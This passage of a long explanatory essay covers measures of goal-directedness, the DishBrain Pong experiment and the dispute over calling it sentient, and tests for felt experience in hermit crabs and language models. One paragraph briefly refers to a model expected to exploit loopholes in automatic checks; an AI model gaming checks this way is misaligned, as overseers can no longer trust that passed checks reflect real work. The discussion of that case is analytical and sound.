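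The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simpler pattern than Brown and makes more errors. If Jones is right 70% of the time, he gains an average of 40p for each £1 he bets at even odds. If Brown is right 95% of the time, he gains 90p. But if Jones can place three bets in the time Brown takes to calculate one, Jones gains £1.20 to Brown's 90p. Both patterns are real because each predicts the dots well enough to make a profit.

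The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett answers that natural selection can produce things that follow a rule without containing a statement of it, as birds' wings follow the principles of aerodynamics. By his test, the flatworms that regrow two heads have a goal if attributing one to them gives a shorter description of what they do, even if their tissue contains no separate set point. The test therefore can't replace experiments to find a stored goal and try to rewrite it.

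In a 2016 essay, the AI researcher Rich Sutton used Dennett's idea to fill a gap in John McCarthy's definition of intelligence. McCarthy had defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, which leaves open what it is to have a goal. According to Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton*, Sutton proposed that a system is goal-seeking if we understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. For example, a resident does best to think of her thermostat as trying to keep the house warm, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts.

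This gives two verdicts on one thermostat, but the resident and the technician aren't disagreeing, because she wants to know how warm the house will be tomorrow and he wants to know why the furnace stayed off last night. The word "usefully" makes the answer depend more on a person's purposes than Dennett's compression test does, since the shortest description of the data is the same for both of them.

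### Persuadability and the price of control

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin turns the intentional stance into an engineering test by arranging systems along an axis of *persuadability*, according to which kind of intervention best changes their behavior. A mechanical clock responds only to rewiring, a homeostatic circuit has a set point that can be reset, many animals respond to training, and people respond to arguments. To place a system, an experimenter tries different interventions and compares the prediction and control she gains with the effort and knowledge she puts in.

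In Levin's example of the pigeon and the dance videos, an experimenter controlling the bird through its neurons would have to read what it sees from individual cells, work out which kind of video it is, and then stimulate other cells to make the bird walk to a button and press it. Levin doubts that anyone will manage this in our lifetimes. A trainer doesn't need to know anything about neurons, because the pigeon does most of the computation itself.

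The difference is obvious without calculation, and Levin doesn't put numbers on either side. Closer cases would need common units. Control could be measured in bits, by how much an intervention reduces our uncertainty about what the bird will do. With two buttons, a bird that chooses at random gives 0 bits, one that is right 75% of the time gives 0.19, and one that is right 90% of the time gives 0.53. Effort could be measured in hours of work.

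Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 hours of training gets one pigeon to 90%, and 500 hours of engineering and surgery gets another to 75%. Training then gives about 70 times as much control per hour. But if 495 of the 500 hours went into designing the equipment, and fitting it takes 5 hours per bird, then over a thousand birds the electrodes take about 5.5 hours each and give slightly more control per hour than training. The pigeon's position on the axis would have changed without any change in pigeons themselves.

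The choice of task also matters. *Progress of Micro-Stimulation Techniques to Alter Pigeons’ Motor Behavior* reviews work in which engineers alter how pigeons move by stimulating their brains, and *Modulation Steering Motion by Quantitative Electrical Stimulation in Pigeon Robots* lists insects, geckos and rats among the other animals used in this way. An electrode might well work better than training for making a bird turn left at a moment the operator chooses. Similarly, an anaesthetic stops a man talking more quickly and reliably than an argument does, but this doesn't show that he can't be reasoned with. A fair comparison would need a wide range of tasks, agreed in advance, and a rule for how much of people's existing knowledge to count towards each method.

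Levin and Resnik accept that detecting agency is "fallible, observer-dependent (not objective), and empirical", and that control depends on the observer's skill. They concede more than they need to. If a novice fails to train a pigeon that a professional could train in a week, we still call the pigeon trainable. We could define persuadability by the best result that anyone could get for a given effort, whether or not anyone has achieved it. Dennett similarly treats patterns as real whether or not anyone has found a short description of them. Each experimenter's result would then show only that the system is at least that persuadable.

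### The case against an objective measure

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They say a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. Their main target is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random choice does.

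The measure gives odd results in some cases. In a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that searches hard and a mouse that wanders at random both score 0. A stone that can't move also scores 0. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random behaviour is again as good as any other.

Rajcic and Søgaard say such problems could easily be fixed, and the stone's score seems right anyway. The maze without cheese is more troubling, because a mouse can surely look for cheese that isn't there. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method, which compares an agent's performance with its abilities, could in theory help. But in that maze, the mouse's actual performance, random performance and performance using its full abilities would all be zero, so the formula would give 0 divided by 0. The practical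 solution is to test the mouse in a maze with some cheese.

The next problem is how finely to specify a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and it might or might not still go if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. An experimenter can test any one of these possibilities. If ten yes-or-no questions define 1,024 possible goals, ten good experiments could in principle pick out one of them. But nobody has a complete list of questions, so there will always be finer goals that the experiments haven't separated. This limits how precisely we can state the mouse's goal, but whether it would take cream cheese instead is still a fact about the mouse.

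The example then has two mice in the maze, each able to smell the cheese and see what the other decides. If the mice are competing and one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's decisions now depend on the other's, which MEG's single-agent model doesn't allow for. Game theory can handle this, but the computation grows exponentially. If each mouse makes ten two-way choices, there are already about a million possible joint histories.

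This shows that goal-directedness can be very hard to calculate, not that there is nothing objective to calculate. Nobody can work out now whether it will rain on a given day next year, but there will be a fact about whether it does. Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept this, since they grant that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

Identifying a goal by looking inside the system is also difficult. Two systems may pursue the same goal through completely different internal arrangements. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system, as with a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow.

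Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights, but grant that the classifier might be at fault.

Raw weights are an unpromising place to look for a network's goals. Ten interchangeable hidden units, for example, can be reordered in about 3.6 million ways without changing what the network does. Comparing the networks' outputs on the same inputs would presumably have separated the two groups, since they had learned to sort different data. The experiment is therefore evidence against reading goals from raw weights, but it provides little evidence about whether the networks differed.

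They propose simulation instead of measurement. Researchers would put many agents in a realistic artificial environment and watch how goal-directed behaviour develops as conditions change, without assuming that any agent contains a goal. This approach is appealing for safety testing because a tester can count harmful actions without naming the goal behind them. They acknowledge, however, that people may later use AI agents in ways that today's simulations don't include. They also want to observe features such as persistence, but an agent persists in pursuing a goal, so whoever scores its persistence has to name that goal.

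### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues, most of whom work on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, reach a similar position with a different argument. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that each of these four properties depends on a choice, and call the four choices together a reference frame.

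| What an agent needs | What the observer has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A boundary | What counts as inside the system | A person with a stick, where the stick may or may not be part of the agent |
| Its own actions | Which causal variables to include | One choice of variables reveals an agent and another doesn't |
| A goal | What counts as meaningful pursuit of a goal | A rock that "wants" to roll downhill |
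| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs |

An ordinary thermostat illustrates the last row. It always follows the same rule, turning the furnace on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. It therefore adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change.

Abel and colleagues' argument about goals relies on the fact that any behaviour maximises some reward, even if that reward is zero for every outcome. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs "20 °C" can count as having the goal of doing so. Excluding such cases requires a further principle, and they call the choice of principle arbitrary. They leave a formal definition of a frame and a way of choosing between frames to later work.

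An observer does have to choose a frame, but calling that choice arbitrary goes too far. There are many ways to divide an animal into parts, and a surgeon still has good reasons to prefer some. Similarly, if somebody opens a window, a working thermostat runs the furnace for longer and a broken one doesn't respond. An observer can call both goal-directed, but she can't choose a frame in which they respond alike.

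### The comparison with velocity

Something can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. If a woman walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform. Anyone who measures correctly from the platform will get 31.

Measures of goal-directedness can be objective in the sense that researchers who use the same variables, goal and record of behaviour should all calculate the same MEG score. They should also calculate the same search efficiency K once they have agreed on a null model. A score can therefore depend on a modelling framework without being subjective, just as velocity depends on a frame of reference.

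The comparison breaks down when we change frames. To convert a velocity from the train to the platform, we add 30, and this works for every passenger. Two passengers with the same velocity relative to the train always have the same velocity relative to the platform. (At speeds near that of light the rule is more complicated, but there still is one.)

MEG scores have no such rule. One robot in the corridor always makes the same ten moves and finishes two squares to the right, while another picks at random from the 210 routes that end there.

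| Robot | Score if only the final square matters | Score if every position matters |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the same route | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| Picks a route at random | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The robots tie in one frame and differ greatly in the other, so no formula could turn the first score into the second. A researcher with the full record of moves can calculate both, but only because the record contains the variables both frames need. If a colleague thinks the robots are following a smell that nobody recorded, someone will have to run the experiment again. Changing the problem space for K is at least as bad, because the costs, the moves and the random searcher may all change together.

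The choice of frame also matters a good deal for goals, whereas physics gives us no reason to prefer the train to the platform. The frame that predicts best isn't always the right one. Counting every position gives the best prediction of the first robot, but it treats a fixed routine as a goal. To find out whether the robot is heading for the final square, we have to push it one square to the left and see whether it makes up the difference, and the result is the same in every frame.

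### When two observers disagree

If two observers give the same system different scores in the same frame, at least one of them has made a mistake, and they can check each other's data and arithmetic. If their frames use different variables, scores of 1.6 and 6.9 may both be correct, so a score means very little unless its frame is stated.

Two observers who attribute different goals to the same system may disagree about what it will do. Suppose one thinks a mouse is looking for cheese and the other thinks it is looking for something yellow. In a maze with yellow cheese, both correctly predict every turn the mouse takes. But if they put white cheese at one end and yellow wax at the other, one of them will have to revise her view whichever way the mouse goes.

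Sometimes no test can distinguish between two descriptions. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person may be about equally good and better than any other, and that no further fact then determines which is correct. But people can easily draw this conclusion too early, because two descriptions that fit every test so far may lead to different predictions in conditions nobody has tried. The two readers of Sol's record are in this position until somebody tells the model that the automatic checks won't count. An engineer deciding today whether to leave the loopholes open doesn't need to know which reader is right, since both expect the model to use them.

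## Sentience defined as responsiveness and the neurons that played Pong

In October 2022, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* that brain cells in a dish had learned to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. The researchers, several of them from the Melbourne company Cortical Labs, called the cells sentient in the sense of being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Critics doubted that this was sentience. Neuroscientists could not settle the argument as easily as a disagreement about a mouse's goal, which people can usually test by building another maze.

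### A dish that moves a paddle

The team used neurons from the brains of mouse embryos and human neurons grown from stem cells. The Murdoch Children's Research Institute supplied the stem cells, which came from reprogrammed skin cells. The team spread roughly 800,000 to a million cells in a single layer over a chip with about 26,000 electrodes. A computer recorded from 1,024 of these and sent signals through eight sites within the area it was recording from. The team called the whole system DishBrain.

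The game has one paddle, which moves up and down, and a ball that bounces off the walls. It runs in a loop.

1. *The computer reports the ball's position.* It pulses one of the eight electrodes, and which one it picks depends on how far the ball is above or below the paddle. The pulses come 4 times a second when the ball is at the far wall, 22 times when it is halfway, and 40 times when it reaches the paddle's wall.
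2. *The cells move the paddle.* Every hundredth of a second, the computer counts the electrical spikes in two "motor regions" of the chip. More activity in one moves the paddle up, and more in the other moves it down.
3. *A hit brings a predictable signal.* All eight electrodes pulse together, 100 times a second, for a tenth of a second.
4. *A miss brings an unpredictable one.* For four seconds, the computer sends pulses at twice the usual voltage to random electrodes at random moments. After a four-second pause, the ball sets off again in a random direction.

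The team fixed the motor regions in advance, so each culture had to organise its activity to suit a layout unrelated to how its cells were connected. The computer did help in one way, by scaling the activity of both regions towards the same level. Otherwise, a culture with one naturally more active region would drive the paddle straight to one end.

### Why noise might work as a penalty

The cells received no food or drug for playing well. The team expected them to improve anyway because of the free energy principle, which Beni and Friston used to distinguish an agent from a cup of tea. (Karl Friston, who developed the principle, also co-wrote the Pong paper.) According to the principle, a system that persists tends to act in ways that make its inputs less surprising. So if the cells receive noise when they miss the ball and orderly input when they hit it, they should come to hit it more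 often.

If the next pulse after a miss is equally likely to come from any of eight electrodes, its location has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty, and the random timing adds more. After a hit, all eight electrodes pulse together at a fixed rate, so neither the location nor the timing is uncertain.

### Whether the cultures learned

The main measure was the average rally length, the number of hits before a miss. If a culture's first four rallies have 0, 1, 0 and 3 hits, its average is 1. Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of each session with the following 15, over 399 sessions.

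| Group | Sessions | What the comparison can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | |
| Chips with nutrient fluid but no cells | 80 | Pulses leaking from the electrodes into the recording |
| Neurons that moved the paddle but got no signals | 42 | Spontaneous activity |
| A simulation with a randomly moving paddle | 38 | Luck |

During pilot work, the team found that the software sometimes registered its own pulses as cell activity, so a signal about the ball could move the paddle without the neurons. They changed the software to ignore the motor regions whenever it sent a pulse, and used chips without cells to check that this had worked.

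Only the two groups of neurons playing the game had longer rallies later in the session, and by then both outperformed every control group. They also missed fewer opening serves. The simulated paddle moved more than any other but did no better, so extra movement doesn't explain these results.

The human neurons started out worse than the empty chips, so some of their improvement was only catching up. The comparison with the controls over the last 15 minutes is therefore better evidence than the improvement.

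The paper's t values, which compare the average gain with its uncertainty, can be used to estimate how consistent the improvement was. They were 10.44 for the human neurons and 6.15 for the mouse neurons. Dividing each by the square root of the number of sessions gives an average gain of about 0.9 standard deviations for the human neurons and 0.6 for the mouse neurons. If the gains followed a bell curve, about 81% of the human sessions and 73% of the mouse sessions would have shown some improvement. This is a clear tendency, but many sessions would have shown no improvement.

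Those t values were calculated as if every session were independent, but the 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures and the 101 mouse sessions from 9. In the worst case, all sessions with the same culture would give the same result, leaving only 11 and 9 independent results. The t values would then fall to about 2.9 and 1.8, and only the human result would pass the usual test of significance. The right values are probably somewhere in between, so the evidence is weaker than the paper's tiny p values suggest, especially for the mouse cells.

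A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures got the usual signals after hits and misses. Others got silence after a miss, and then the ball restarted in a random direction. In the last condition, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle, so a miss had no consequences. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly during a session. Later in the session, those with silent feedback still did better than those with no feedback.

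This fits the theory rather well. When a miss has no consequences, the ball's path is predictable whatever the cells do, so they gain nothing by playing. With silent feedback, a miss still leads to a random restart, which makes the input somewhat less predictable.

But the cells might improve without predicting anything. Suppose the strong random pulses after a miss disrupt the cells' existing connections, while the burst after a hit strengthens them. A culture that misses often would keep changing, and one that hits often would stay roughly as it was. Cultures would then drift towards patterns of activity that hit the ball, because those patterns would be disrupted least. Kagan and colleagues mention that the two signals might stabilise and destabilise connections in this way, and they treat this as a possible mechanism for what the theory describes.

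To separate these effects, an experimenter could record the feedback that one culture receives and play it to a second culture, regardless of how the second performs. If both cultures improve, the pulses themselves are responsible, but if only the first does, the link between its actions and the feedback matters. The team acknowledge that the amount and pattern of stimulation differed between their conditions, and they list stimulation unconnected to the game among future experiments.

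They also measured how varied the cells' activity was, to look for effects of surprise inside the cultures. Activity was less varied during play than at rest and became more varied after the random pulses, as they had predicted. But the variation increased even more after silent feedback, although silence is a less random signal than noise. They call these results supportive but not conclusive.

The improvement also didn't clearly last. Cultures seemed to start again in each session, which the team attribute to using cortical cells, which don't specialise in long-term memory. A rat that got faster at a maze every morning and forgot it by the next would still have learned something each time, but we would want to know whether it got faster because of a memory or a passing change in excitability.

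In comments published by the Science Media Centre (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones accepted that the neurons in dishes could change their responses. She found this unsurprising because networks in the brain learn in the same way, and she called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". It is therefore possible to accept that the neurons learned without accepting the larger claims about them.

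Some of the same researchers later compared the cultures with three standard learning algorithms in *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and Habibollahi, 2024). The algorithms played the same game, with only as much experience as the neurons could get in real time. The neurons learned faster. This is some evidence of efficiency but little evidence of skill, because a program can normally play far more games than that. Scientific American noted in its report on the 2022 experiment that DeepMind's programs had mastered Pong many years earlier.

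### The dispute over the word

In March 2023, the journal that had published the experiment printed a letter signed by 30 researchers, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote it, and the others commented on drafts. The original paper had received enthusiastic press coverage and a widespread negative reaction from scientists, which Balci and colleagues argued was legitimate. They disputed its central claim that a single layer of cultured neurons can organise itself "to display intelligent and sentient behavior".

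The original team, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*. They rejected the charges that they had oversold the work and that their use of such terms was unsupported. They said they had meant "sentience" as a deflationary technical term, one that implies less than the everyday word. The literature on the free energy principle uses other mental words in this way too.

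| Word | Technical meaning |
|---|---|
| Surprise | How improbable an observation is |
| Uncertainty | The average surprise to expect (entropy) |
| Belief | A probability distribution, updated on the evidence |

They pointed out that the published paper defined "sentience" clearly, and that their use of "intelligence" fitted many of the definitions Legg and Hutter had collected. They conceded that their introduction had left out earlier work the critics identified, and said they had lacked the space to include it.

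The definition protects a careful reader from being misled, but "sentience" is in the paper's title, and most people who see a title never reach the definition. The publicity wasn't especially modest either. Science in Public's media release, *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, included the line "Live biological neurons show more about how a brain works than AI ever will".

The other technical words, such as "probability distribution", also cause less trouble than "sentience" because people don't use them to decide how to treat a culture. People often decide how to treat an animal by asking whether it is sentient. In Browning and Birch (2022), *Animal sentience*, the word usually means either the capacity for any subjective experience or the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Responsiveness fits neither meaning, but defining sentience this way has some precedent.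 *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* mentions people who call anything that responds to stimuli sentient, including plants.

In *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, Rouleau and Levin (2023) side with the Pong team. They cite the critics' letter as an example of "gatekeeping", in which scientists refuse to use a mental word for anything without an animal's body, even when someone has defined the word by measurable behaviour. The complaint is fair when the word is "learning". If a rat and a dish of neurons both improve with feedback, and the improvement passes the same tests, we should use the same word for both or explain why not.

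Defining a term by measurable criteria works less well for "sentience", because Rouleau and Levin define it as the capacity for subjective experience, which they say nobody can currently measure directly. By their definition, the Pong experiment might be evidence that the cells were sentient, but it couldn't show that they were. Levin and Resnik later wrote that neither old categories nor everyday usage can rule out such capacities, and that critics must argue from experiments. But the two sides could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether to call the dish sentient, if one meant responsiveness and the other meant feeling.

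The Pong team don't claim that the cells feel anything. *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) reports that the team distinguished sentience from consciousness in a separate commentary, citing blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the brain's visual areas and can respond to objects that they say they can't see. Blindsight is a good example of responsiveness without reported experience, but it is also a good reason not to use one word for the two.

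Milford and colleagues think that DishBrain may well not be conscious, but that a more advanced version might be, at least according to a theory of consciousness based on the same free energy principle. They therefore recommend caution. Finding out whether such a system could suffer would take different tests aimed at felt experience.

### What the definition lets in

The short definition requires a system to respond to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Kagan and colleagues also give two longer requirements for sentient behaviour. The system must learn how it and the world affect each other. It must also infer from its inputs when to act and what its actions will do.

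| System | Meets the short definition? | Meets the longer requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | Only if switching the furnace counts as adaptation | No |
| Thermostat that learns how fast the house warms | Yes | Arguably |
| *E. coli* | Yes | Doubtful |
| Pong program while it is learning | Yes | Arguably |
| The same program after training | Only if its past training counts | It no longer learns |
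| Neurons in the dish | Yes | The first, probably; the second is unproven |

An ordinary thermostat responds to the temperature by a fixed rule. A slightly better one might record that the living room takes 40 minutes to warm by two degrees, and start the furnace at 6:20 to have the room warm by 7:00. It has learned how its action affects the room, and it uses the current temperature to set the start time. It seems to meet every requirement of the definition, although hardly anyone would have moral concerns about unplugging it.

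The bacterium meets the short definition because it resets its receptors when the concentration of a chemical changes. Some people would welcome this result. *De-Anthropomorphizing the Mind* (2025), for example, describes a continuum of sentience and intelligence across living things. But resetting a receptor isn't the same as learning what one's actions do, and the evidence that single cells can learn associations is disputed. So under the longer requirements, a smart thermostat has a better claim to sentience than a bacterium.

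The game-playing program is the hardest case for the Pong team, since it does the same task as the neurons. During training, it takes in the position of the ball, changes its internal settings in response to the results, and learns which moves succeed. The neurons received their information about the ball as electrical pulses from a computer, so the objection that a program receives data rather than sensory impressions would apply to them too. Neither version of the definition mentions living cells, so we can't exclude the program without adding a condition.

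The neurons' place in the table is open to doubt. They may have improved because noise kept breaking up unsuccessful patterns, which wouldn't require them to infer what the paddle would do. The team describe a video in which the paddle, after a hit, often moves to where the ball will return before the ball has reached the far wall. That would be good evidence of prediction if it happened more often than in the control groups, and counting such moves would be a fairly simple way to check.

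### Agreeing on names

Both sides of the 2023 exchange thought definitions mattered, and the Pong team proposed that papers include glossaries. In *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems* (Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues, 2024), the team and co-authors including Levin instead invited researchers from many fields to agree on shared definitions. They now thought a glossary in every paper would burden readers too much, particularly non-experts.

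They mainly suggest that authors say whether they are using a word in an *empirical* way, to refer to something measurable, or in a *nominally qualitative* way, to refer to subjective experience. They count "learning" as empirical, because experimenters can measure changes in behaviour over time, and "phenomenal consciousness" as nominally qualitative, because nobody has a robust measure of it. Some words could have both uses, and "sentience" is an obvious example. If the 2022 paper had marked it as empirical, critics would have had less reason to think that the word referred to feeling.

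They propose reaching agreement through a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a statistical summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Large language models would survey existing definitions to provide a starting point. If the experts still disagree about a word, a weighted majority vote would decide.

A vote is a reasonable way to choose a label. Chemists need to agree on what to call a compound, and it doesn't matter much which name they pick. But if 70% of the weighted votes defined "sentience" as adaptive responsiveness, the thermostat that learns how fast a house warms would count as sentient, and a regulator who wanted to know whether a dish of neurons could suffer would need a different word for the question. It would probably be better to call the Pong result "adaptive responsiveness" or "learning from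 feedback", since these are no harder to measure than "sentience" in this sense and much less likely to be misread.

Researchers don't yet seem to have settled on common terms for combinations of living tissue and machines. The 2025 review *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface* describes a "babel of terms" and a lack of full agreement on how closely the parts must be connected or which of them is the agent.

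## Tests for felt experience

Nobody can observe another creature's pain directly, so researchers look for something measurable that tends to accompany it, such as a choice that involves a sacrifice, a kind of learning, a pattern of brain activity, or a design feature that some theory links to consciousness. These measurements are stronger evidence of sentience when things that feel nothing would rarely give the same result.

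### Crabs that give up a good shell

A person who touches a hot pan pulls her hand away before she feels any pain, because the reflex runs through the spinal cord and the pain takes longer to arrive. An animal that jerks away from a shock might have the reflex without feeling pain. To tell the two apart, Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, recommends making the animal give up something valuable to escape. Unlike a reflex, a decision to escape should depend on how much the animal would lose.

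Hermit crabs protect their soft bodies with empty snail shells, and they prefer the shells of some species to those of others. In 2009, Mirjam Appel and Robert Elwood put crabs in either a preferred or a less preferred kind and shocked them inside the shell every two seconds, making each shock stronger than the last. Crabs left the less preferred shells at 14.99 volts on average and the preferred shells at 17.7 volts, about 18% higher. The kind of shell made no difference to the voltage at which the crabs first flinched, according to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*. The crabs therefore seem to flinch by reflex but decide when to leave the shell.

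In a second experiment, Elwood and Appel (2009), in *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, gave each crab ten weak shocks of 8 volts. Few crabs left their shells, but those in less preferred shells were more likely to leave. The researchers then offered the remaining crabs a new shell. Shocked crabs approached it sooner, inspected it less and were more likely to move in. In a later experiment, similar changes appeared a day after the shocks, which is much too long for a reflex.

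Crabs were also less likely to leave their shells to escape the shocks when they could smell a predator. As the voltage rose in steps to a maximum of 25 volts, 95% of crabs in plain water left their shells, as did 80% of those that could smell a harmless animal, but only 41% of those that could smell a predator. The crabs that left did so at about the same voltage in all three groups. This counts slightly against the idea that crabs weigh pain gradually against danger, since we might expect those that smelled a predator to leave at higher voltages. But the shocks stopped at 25 volts, so the experiment couldn't measure how much more the crabs that stayed would have endured.

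The inference from trade-offs to pain relies on a comparison with people, who will put up with cold for money, or with tiredness to escape the cold. The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that pleasure and pain are the common currency in which we compare such options. If crabs weigh shocks against shells, perhaps they also do it by comparing pleasure and pain.

In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, Brown and Birch (2025) discuss the main criticisms of this step, though they don't think the criticisms undermine trade-off evidence in general. One criticism is that the worm *C. elegans* makes simple trade-offs through a mechanism that is probably too simple for conscious experience. An even simpler mechanism can make trade-offs too. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 °C lets the room cool by one degree for every pound that an hour's heating costs, so the room cools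 to 19 °C at £1 an hour and 18 °C at £2. The thermostat trades warmth against money, but hardly anyone would conclude that it feels cold.

The comparison with people is also less secure than it looks. Brown argued in an earlier commentary that it isn't clear that even humans have a common currency in what they feel. Pain may capture attention and make it harder to weigh other needs, in which case a very smooth trade-off might be slight evidence against pain.

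Elwood writes that there is "no proof of pain from these studies", and he relies instead on accumulating many kinds of evidence. That seems right, because the crab experiments rule out a simple reflex but don't show that the process behind the crabs' behavior is felt.

### Offering language models points and pain

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) adapted the test for nine language models, running each prompt 50 times. The models had to choose 1, 2 or 3, and were told that they would receive that many points and that their goal was to get as many as possible. With no other conditions, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs. In one version, the models were also told that choosing 3 would bring momentary pain, rated from 1 to 10 or described as anything from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In another, they were told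 instead that choosing 2 would bring pleasure.

The table gives some of the results for pain on the numerical scale.

| Model | Effect of each extra point of pain on the odds of choosing 3 | Overall pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Multiplied by 0.06 | Switched from seeking points to avoiding pain |
| GPT-4o | Multiplied by 0.20 | Switched |
| Command R+ | Multiplied by 0.23 | Switched |
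| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiplied by 0.90 | Changed very little |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, PaLM 2 | None | Avoided pain at every level |

A multiplier of 0.06 means the model switches very sharply. If the odds of choosing 3 are 16 to 1 at one level of pain, the model chooses it 94% of the time. One point higher, the odds are about even, and two points higher, the model chooses 3 about 5% of the time.

This is much weaker evidence of feeling than the crabs' behaviour, although the two look similar. The crabs received real shocks, whereas the models were only given a sentence about pain. The models had also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people often accept a mild pain for some gain and refuse a severe one. A system that has learned to continue such writing should make similar choices whether or not it feels anything. Keeling and colleagues call this the risk of "gaming" the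 test, although it doesn't require the model to intend to deceive.

The models' later training also makes the results harder to interpret. Developers had trained some of them to avoid harmful content, which might explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro refused even the mildest pain. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to seeking points when the pain was "excruciating", perhaps because it didn't rank those words as people do, a problem that doesn't arise when crabs are given electric shocks.

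*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) shows how much wording can matter in the same game. Gemma-2-9b-it, a small Google model, chose pleasure over points about 98% of the time when the intensity was a number from 1 to 10, but only once in 400 runs when it was described in words, even though the words went up to "exhilarating". A preference that depends this much on notation is hard to interpret as a desire for pleasure. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) raises the related worry that models may rely on the everyday meaning of "pain" or just compare intensities, and it extends the method to rewards and penalties that don't use such words.

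A more direct approach changes the model's internal activity. *The Pain Axis* (2026) describes adding a pattern associated with pain to the activity of three Qwen 2.5 models, which made them produce expressions of pain. The researchers also gave the models a relief button. Pressing it removed the added pattern in one condition and did nothing in another, but the model wasn't told which. The researchers wanted to know whether a model would stop pressing once the pattern was removed and continue if it wasn't.

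This test doesn't rely on a stated penalty, and the fake button is a good control, but a thermostat would pass it. A thermostat switches off a working furnace once the room is warm but keeps signaling for heat if the furnace is broken. The researchers also had to train the models beforehand to stop saying that, as AIs, they don't experience pain, so the results may not apply to the versions people use. The models were also trained on human writing, in which people in pain usually try to stop it.

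### How much an animal can learn

Two Israeli researchers, the neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary theorist Eva Jablonka, look for sentience in what an animal can learn. Simple conditioning won't do, since Levin and Resnik describe even networks of genes as capable of it. In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), Ginsburg and Jablonka propose a higher threshold, which they call unlimited associative learning. An animal that reaches it can do roughly five things:

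- learn about a combination of features as something distinct from each feature alone
- learn about things that are new to it and have no inborn meaning
- link two events with a gap between them
- use one learned signal to learn another
- quickly revise the value it gives to a signal

Suppose a rat gets food after a light alone or a sound alone, but not after both together. A learner that gives each signal its own value and adds the values will expect two portions after both, when none comes. To predict the food correctly, the rat has to treat the combination as a separate signal. Ten features that can each be present or absent give 1,023 combinations with at least one present, and the learning is called "unlimited" because the animal could learn about any of them.

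Ginsburg and Jablonka treat unlimited associative learning as a sign of feeling, not as feeling itself. They start from abilities that many scientists consider necessary for even minimal consciousness, such as binding features into one object, retaining the recent past, giving things value, and distinguishing oneself from the world. They argue that an animal needs all of these working together to learn in this way, so the learning is a sign that the whole system is present. By this test, most vertebrates, some arthropods and animals such as octopuses probably qualify.

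Some support comes from experiments on people. In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire played volunteers a tone and then blew a puff of air at their eyes. When the tone was still playing as the puff arrived, people learned to blink at the tone whether or not they had noticed the connection. When a short silence separated the tone from the puff, only those who had noticed the connection learned. This suggests that people need awareness for at least one of the five abilities.

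Tests on animals often leave much of the full list untested. In one experiment that Elwood reviews, shore crabs could hide in either of two shelters, one of which gave them shocks. After two trials, the crabs that had received shocks were more likely to switch to the other shelter. But when a barrier let them reach only one shelter at a time, they didn't seem to learn which one was safe. We can't tell from either result whether a crab could learn about a combination of a light and a sound.

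Failing the test is weak evidence that an animal feels nothing, since a person with severe memory loss may learn very little and still be in pain. Passing is better evidence of feeling, but mainly in animals. An engineer can solve the problem of the light and the sound with a network of three or four artificial neurons, and add a memory to handle gaps. Evolution may have had only one practical way to produce unlimited learning, which happened to involve feeling, but an engineer can try others.

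### The echo of a magnetic pulse

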